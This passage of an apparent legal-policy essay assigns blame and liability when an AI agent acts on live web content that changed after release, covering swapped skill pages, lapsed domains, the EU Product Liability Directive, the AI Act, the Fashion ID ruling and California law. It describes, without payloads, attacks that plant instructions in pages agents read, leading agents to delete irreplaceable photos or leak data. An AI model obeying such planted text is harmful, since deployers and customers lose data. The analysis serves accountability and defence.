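Builders also object that if they must answer for the content of a live page, they may switch to old copies and miss the vendor's corrections.

Builders are careless when they give unreviewed text too much power, not merely when they read live pages. A builder who lets live documentation trigger restarts but requires an approved instruction for deletions should not be blamed merely for using the live page. A builder who saves a fixed copy and never updates it is also careless, and should answer for harm that the current page would have prevented. Builders therefore cannot avoid responsibility simply by choosing a live page or a fixed copy.

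### A stranger buys a lapsed domain

An organisation closes and lets its domain name expire. A stranger registers the name and publishes harmful instructions at an address that an agent still reads.

The stranger is to blame for the instructions but not for buying the domain, since registering an expired name is normally harmless. The former owner can't have a duty to renew a domain forever for readers it has never met. But if it knew that agents relied on the page, it could easily have posted a notice before closing it. The builder had the best opportunity to prevent the harm, by limiting the agent's powers or periodically checking who controlled its sources.

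The new owner of a web address may also be innocent. Suppose the owner sells a different product and publishes an accurate guide to resetting it, and the agent applies those steps to the deployer's database. There is no attacker and the page contains no mistake, so only the builder is to blame, for treating the address as proof of who wrote the page.

### A marketplace skill's linked page changes

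If an attacker swaps the page behind an installed skill's link, as AIR did in its experiment, builders and marketplaces may say that the attacker is to blame and that they are victims too.

The careless parties may be victims too, but the attacker's guilt doesn't reduce their blame. If a bank leaves its vault open, the thief is no less guilty and the bank is still careless. Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total, because the customer should recover its loss only once. The attacker ought to pay all of it, but attackers are often impossible to find, and the customer shouldn't bear that risk. The careless parties should therefore pay the customer and then try to recover the money from the attacker.

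A marketplace can recheck linked pages once for everyone who installed the skill, which takes far less work than having thousands of users each do it. It may also be the only party with a list of those users. Even a marketplace that promised no checks should therefore remove the skill and warn them. One that advertised its skills as safe but never looked at the links should also help pay the compensation.

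The table assumes that the agent could do serious harm by acting on unreviewed text, and that the victim is a customer who had no say in the arrangement. A company with two roles owes everything listed in both rows.

| | Insider edits the runbook | Vendor's honest mistake | Stranger buys a lapsed domain | Skill's linked page swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Blame for the missing limits; a safer design | The same, with less blame if a careful engineer would also have followed the page | Blame for the missing limits; removal of the address | Blame if any skill could install software unchecked; a safer design |
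| Deployer | Compensation and an explanation; blame if it knew the risk and ignored it | Compensation, partly recoverable from the vendor; an explanation | Compensation and an explanation | Compensation, recoverable from those at fault; an explanation |
| User | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Blame only for ignoring a clear warning |
| Publisher | Review of who may edit the page; little blame for an editor who acted in good faith | A correction and a warning; blame and part of the compensation if careless towards human readers | From the former owner, notice to any readers it knew of | The same as the attacker if they are one person; otherwise a warning and a corrected link |
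| Marketplace | Not involved | Not involved | Removal of any listed skills that use the address | Removal and a warning to users; part of the compensation if it promised checks it didn't make |
| Attacker | Blame and full compensation, if the insider meant harm | There is none | Blame and full compensation, if the buyer meant harm | Blame and full compensation |

The deployer owes compensation in all four cases, even if it was careful. It decided to run the agent and gains from it, while the customer did neither. It can also usually spread the loss through insurance or prices, which Calabresi considers a benefit in itself because a loss does less damage when many people share it. This reasoning is weaker for a hobbyist who runs one agent at home and has no customers to share the cost. If nobody was careless and the deployer can't pay, the victim bears the loss unless insurance or a public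 fund covers it.

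## What does the law say about content that changed after release?

European product liability law starts with the manufacturer, although the deployer may be the fairest party to compensate a harmed customer. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, manufacturers must pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were careful. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive covers software, including AI systems, and has rules for products that change after their sale.

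The directive applies only to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.) The incidents described earlier all happened before then, and no court could have applied the directive to an agent by that date. Any account of how it treats live content is therefore based on its text, not on decided cases.

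Suppose a company builds an on-call agent, configures it to read a troubleshooting page on a database vendor's website, and sells it to a photo storage service. An attacker later replaces the page's text. The agent follows the new instructions and deletes a stack that held the only copies of thousands of family photographs.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The European Union treats AI developers as manufacturers and software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. This is set out in the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent is also a manufacturer, as the French trade publication ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out to firms that sell agents.

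The photo service is the deployer, and Article 8 doesn't list companies that merely use a product among the liable parties. But the service could count as a manufacturer if it built the agent itself, since the definition covers products that a company develops for its own use. It could also count as one if it substantially modified an agent it bought, perhaps by connecting it to new sources and giving it the power to delete stacks. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's purpose or performance in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. The photo storage software may also be a product, because the directive includes software supplied as a service. Customers could then argue that the software is defective because it lost their photographs.

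The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a free skill this way can't be liable under it for the skill's defects. This holds even if a builder includes the skill in a commercial agent, though the builder can then be liable for those defects.

Online marketplaces are also mostly protected from liability. A platform that only connects buyers and sellers is liable only if it leads an average consumer to believe that the platform, or a trader under its control, is supplying the product. Even then, it can avoid liability by identifying a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

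### Which losses the directive covers

Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table applies Article 6 and its recitals to losses an agent might cause, assuming the victim can prove a defect.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury after an agent shuts down hospital software | Yes |
| The only copies of a private customer's photographs | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
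| Photographs that the customer can download again for free | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
| A shop's order records | No, because the shop uses them professionally |
| A payment to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Copied passwords or emails | Not as such, because a leak doesn't destroy data |

Most of the harm in the earlier incidents would therefore fall outside the directive even if the products were new. The copied Paperclip skills stole passwords, and postmark-mcp copied emails. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. It also notes that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money.

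The directive still lets victims bring claims under contracts, data protection law and national rules on negligence, so the shop could sue the company that stored its records. It would have to prove whatever the law it sues under requires, which may include carelessness. A manufacturer can't use its terms and conditions to limit what it owes victims for losses that the directive covers.

### When approving a source counts as controlling it

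The directive uses "manufacturer's control" in a broader sense than the technical control described earlier. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it connects a component to the product or "authorises or consents to" a third party connecting or supplying the component. The same test applies to modifications of the product. A manufacturer also keeps control as long as it can supply software updates, directly or through someone else.

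So under the directive, a manufacturer's consent can amount to control, even over versions it has never seen. In one example from the recitals, a manufacturer sells a smart television as including a video app, which the buyer later downloads from a third party's website. If the app becomes defective after the sale, the television manufacturer is liable alongside the app's manufacturer. This is nearly the opposite of the version non-inheritance that Zhu and Wang propose, because the television manufacturer remains responsible after the app changes.

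A manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a component. If an instruction page can be a component at all, these limits on consent suggest the following results.

| How the agent came to read the page | Is the page within the builder's control? |
|---|---|
| The builder put its address in the configuration | Yes, because the builder made the connection |
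| The builder sells the agent as including the vendor's live guide | Yes, because the guide is presented as part of the product |
| The deployer added the page to an agent that can read any address | Probably not, because the builder only made it possible |
| The builder's manual recommends the vendor, and the deployer added the page | Probably not, although a detailed instruction to add it might go beyond a recommendation |
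| The agent found the page through a web search | Unclear, because the builder supplied the search but never chose the page |

A builder who leaves the choice of sources to customers, as in the third row, can still be liable if the agent itself is unsafe, for instance because it will follow an instruction on any page to delete a stack.

The German government says it is extending liability because manufacturers often keep control of a product through updates or connected digital services, and so can still prevent defects after it has left production (Deutscher Bundestag, *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). This reasoning fits a service run by the manufacturer better than a vendor's website. Our builder can't correct the vendor's page, but it can update the agent to stop reading the page or to ask an engineer before deleting anything.

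In *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Irish law firm Matheson advises makers of medicines and medical devices to establish who can change each digital element that affects safety, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act. Someone building an AI agent could ask the same questions about every address in its configuration.

### Is a documentation page part of the product?

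The builder's control over the page matters only if the page is a component, and here the directive points in two directions.

The builder's best argument relies on recital 13, which states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product" and that product liability rules shouldn't apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books, media files or mere source code. The builder can argue that a troubleshooting page is much like a chapter of an e-book, because a vendor wrote it for people to read. Wrong or malicious text on the page would then be bad information, which the directive doesn't cover.

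The victims' best argument is that a component can be something other than a product, including any intangible item or "related service" that is integrated into a product or connected to it. A related service is a digital service without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions. The recitals give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as one example. Although traffic data is information, the navigation system needs it to work, and the directive treats its supply as part of the product. An agent that can't repair the database without the vendor's live page relies on that page in a similar way.

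The comparison with a navigation system is closer for some agents than for others. A page that the agent opens only occasionally and can usually manage without is hard to describe as a service the agent needs. A wiki that supplies every step of every repair is easier to describe that way. The navigation system's maker has also probably arranged for a supplier to send the data in a fixed format, whereas the vendor may not know the agent exists.

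Digital manufacturing files count as products, although other digital files don't, because they contain the information a machine needs to make a physical object. A faulty design file for a 3D printer can therefore lead to liability. Victims could argue that a runbook works the same way, since a machine carries it out without a person reading it first. But the definition requires the file to be for producing a tangible item, and deleting a stack doesn't produce one. The builder could add that lawmakers would have included other files that machines follow if they had wanted to.

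Victims have a reasonable case if the builder chose the page and the agent can't do its job without it, but a weak one if the agent merely happened to consult the page. A court could rule either way, because the law's text doesn't mention instructions that an agent reads.

### Why the agent itself may be defective

The victims of the photo deletion may not need to win that argument. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victims could say that an agent that follows an unreviewed page's instructions to delete irreplaceable data was already unsafe when it was sold, whatever the page's legal status.

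Under the directive, a court has to consider how other connected products may foreseeably affect the agent, and a weakness in cybersecurity can make a product defective. According to recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A warning that "the agent may follow incorrect instructions" wouldn't be enough, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

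The builder could also argue that the agent was supposed to follow the page, and that live documentation prevents the errors that old copies cause. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the victims couldn't win just by finding a competitor whose agent checks content hashes. They would have to persuade the court that people can expect a limit on deletions or a comparable safeguard. That argument seems promising for deleted photographs, because a builder can easily add such a limit, and weaker for harm that nobody could easily have prevented.

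A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defence fails if the defect is the missing limit, which was missing from the start. If the defect is the page, the defence would normally apply, because the attacker swapped the page months after the sale. But Article 11(2) removes the defence when the defect comes from software or a related service within the manufacturer's control, so the outcome then depends on whether the page is a related service.

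The same article also removes the defence when the product is defective because it lacks updates needed to keep it safe. If the builder learned of the swap at noon and could have blocked the page by updating all its agents, but did nothing before the deletion that night, the victims could base their claim on the missing update. The directive imposes no general duty to provide updates, and the builder wouldn't be liable on this ground if it had supplied an update that the photo service failed to install.

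A builder might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect while the builder controlled the agent. The test for this defence is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the builder knew. Since researchers have published working attacks and measurements of changing sources, the defence looks weak for an agent sold after December 2026. Its availability also depends on the country. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025; updated by the law firm Covington in August 2026) lists nine countries that have kept the defence in their laws or drafts, including Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out.

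### The attacker doesn't reduce the builder's liability

Once the victims have proved a defect, Article 13 doesn't let the builder reduce its liability because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The third party doesn't have to be malicious, so the rule also applies if the vendor published a wrong command by mistake.

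The builder isn't liable under the directive if the court finds that the agent was as safe as the public could expect and that the page wasn't a defective component. The victims would then have to pursue the attacker or rely on other law.

Victims' own fault can reduce their compensation. The recitals give the example of a person who negligently fails to install an update. Our builder might argue that customers who kept no second copy of their photographs were also at fault, though people often pay for online storage so that they have a safe copy.

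If more than one company is liable, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can try to recover money from the others. Suppose restoring a customer's photographs costs €4,000, the agent was defective, and a court treats the vendor's page as a defective component. The customer could collect the full €4,000 from the agent's builder, who could then try to recover money from the vendor under national law.

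The vendor would have a good reply, because a component's manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that comes from the finished product's design. The vendor could repeat its moral objection that it wrote the page for engineers, not agents, but it would have to prove this in court.

### How victims can get the evidence

The photo service's customers won't have the agent's logs or the old version of the page. Under Article 9, if they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court must be able to order the builder to disclose relevant evidence. The builder may have to compile existing information into a new document, such as a timeline of what the agent fetched and did. If it refuses to disclose the evidence, the court must presume the agent was defective, though the builder can try to disprove this.

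The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when proof would be excessively difficult for technical reasons. The victims still have to show that the defect or the link is likely, but they don't have to explain how the model works. This would help them if the builder's records show what the agent read but the model is no longer available to rerun.

With live content, the page's publisher holds some of the most important evidence but may not be a party to the case. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany's parliament amended the government's draft so that courts can also order third parties, including suppliers and providers of software or services, to disclose evidence. A court could presumably order the publisher to produce the page's edit history or server logs, if anyone kept them. The publisher could refuse to reveal trade secrets, but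 it could face penalties for refusing without a good reason. Its failure to disclose wouldn't create a presumption against the builder.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries must write the Product Liability Directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and many were running late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 countries in August. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 others had prepared drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, although its government expected to meet the deadline.

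The delays matter because the directive doesn't apply directly in the member states. A victim in a country that has missed the deadline may have to start from the old national rules, which are based on a 1985 directive. The EU says new technology has made the meaning of "product" in that directive uncertain.

The old rules still govern products that reached the market before the new ones applied, even in countries that finished on time. An agent sold in 2025 doesn't come under the new directive merely because it reads a page that changed in 2027. An update could bring the agent under the directive, but only if the update modifies it substantially. A victim may therefore have to find out when the agent was first sold, how much it has changed since, and what the page contained.

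Countries generally can't make the rules stricter or looser, but some differences are appearing. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for how much difficulty a victim must face before a court presumes a defect. Denmark plans to keep a separate rule that makes distributors prove they weren't at fault. That rule could affect a marketplace that sells agents or skills there if a court treats it as a distributor.

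In the United Kingdom, only Northern Ireland has to adopt the directive. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found no significant progress there by September. The rest of the country still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which the Law Commission is reviewing with AI and digital products in mind.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, these include systems used in critical infrastructure, employment and essential services, and safety components of regulated products. The duties cover risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. An agent that restarts a photo service's servers probably isn't high-risk, but one that manages an electricity network may be.

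The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, a builder of a high-risk agent can't rely on the Act to determine what logging or oversight is adequate, and a victim can't point to a breach of them.

Once they apply, they could also affect compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. According to the recitals, this includes products that lack the means to log their operation as EU or national law requires. If the electricity company's agent keeps no log of this kind and a harmful instruction leads to a fire, the victims may no longer have to prove that the agent was defective. The case is harder if the log omits the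 text of fetched pages, because it may meet the legal minimum even though nobody can tell from it what the agent read.

Italy has gone further for harm caused by AI. A decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives victims access to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and the right to claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer. It also creates criminal offences for leaving out mandatory safeguards or unlawfully altering a high-risk system when this endangers life or safety. Prosecutors might struggle to apply the second offence to someone who edits a page that the system reads, because that doesn't obviously alter the system itself.

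The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that might have covered some of the remaining gaps. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses those gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how to assign responsibility among the many companies behind one system. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

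### What a Facebook button can tell us about outside content

European courts have considered a privacy case about a company that put another firm's changing content into its own product. Fashion ID, a German online clothing shop, placed Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook, even if they had no Facebook account and never clicked it. A consumer group sued the shop.

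The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-40/17* (2019) assigned responsibility separately for each data-processing operation. EU data protection law places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Fashion ID could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and sending the data, because it had chosen to embed the button and benefited from the publicity. It therefore had to inform visitors about those steps and get their consent where the law required it. It didn't appear to be a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, since it had no say in that. The Court left the final assessment of the facts to a German court.

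The ruling carries over most directly to personal data that an agent sends out. Suppose a deployer connects its agent to an MCP server that looks up invoices, and the agent sends customers' names to the server. The deployer probably helped to determine that transfer. If the server's operator later sells the names to an advertiser, the deployer can argue that the operator alone decided to sell them. Postmark-mcp is harder to classify, because the tool secretly copied emails while sending them at its users' request.

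Knowledge may also matter. According to 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, Fashion ID was fully aware that the button collected and disclosed data, and had "decisive influence" over both steps. Users of postmark-mcp knew that it sent emails but didn't know about the hidden copies.

The comparison is weaker for instructions that an agent brings in. The judgment concerns duties to protect personal data, not compensation for a deleted stack. The shop also sent data out to Facebook, which later used it outside the shop's influence. When a vendor's page changes, the publisher's new text comes in to the agent, which carries it out with power that its builder or deployer gave it. Under the Court's method of dividing events by operation, the publisher determined the new wording, while the companies behind the agent determined that it would fetch the page, follow it and be able to delete things.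 The deletion is therefore much closer to the shop's sending of data than to Facebook's later use of it.

### California: a company can't blame the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature added the section through *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The section's definition of AI is broad enough to include an agent whose output affects a virtual environment, such as a company's servers.

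The wording covers builders, deployers and users, and probably the model's developer. It doesn't by itself make any of them liable, and someone suing for negligence still has to show a lack of ordinary care. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The section expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

Those exceptions matter when content changed after release. If the photo deletion happened in California, the builder couldn't argue that the agent decided on its own to delete the stack. It could still argue that an attacker changed the page and that it couldn't have foreseen this. The customers could respond by citing the published research on changing sources and the builder's own decision to let a live page trigger deletions. Replaying the run with the old and new text would help show whether the changed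 page caused the deletion.

The attacker's role may therefore help a defendant more in California than under the EU directive. In the EU, the builder of a defective agent owes victims the full amount regardless of what the attacker did. In California, the builder can ask the court to consider the attacker's share of the fault, and the state's other rules for dividing damages determine how much this lowers the payment.

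A business customer can be better off in California than under the EU directive. Section 1714.46 applies to businesses as well as private individuals, and it isn't limited to particular kinds of loss. A shop that lost its order records has no claim under the directive. In California it could sue for negligence, and the defendant couldn't argue that the agent acted alone, but the shop would still have to prove that someone was careless.
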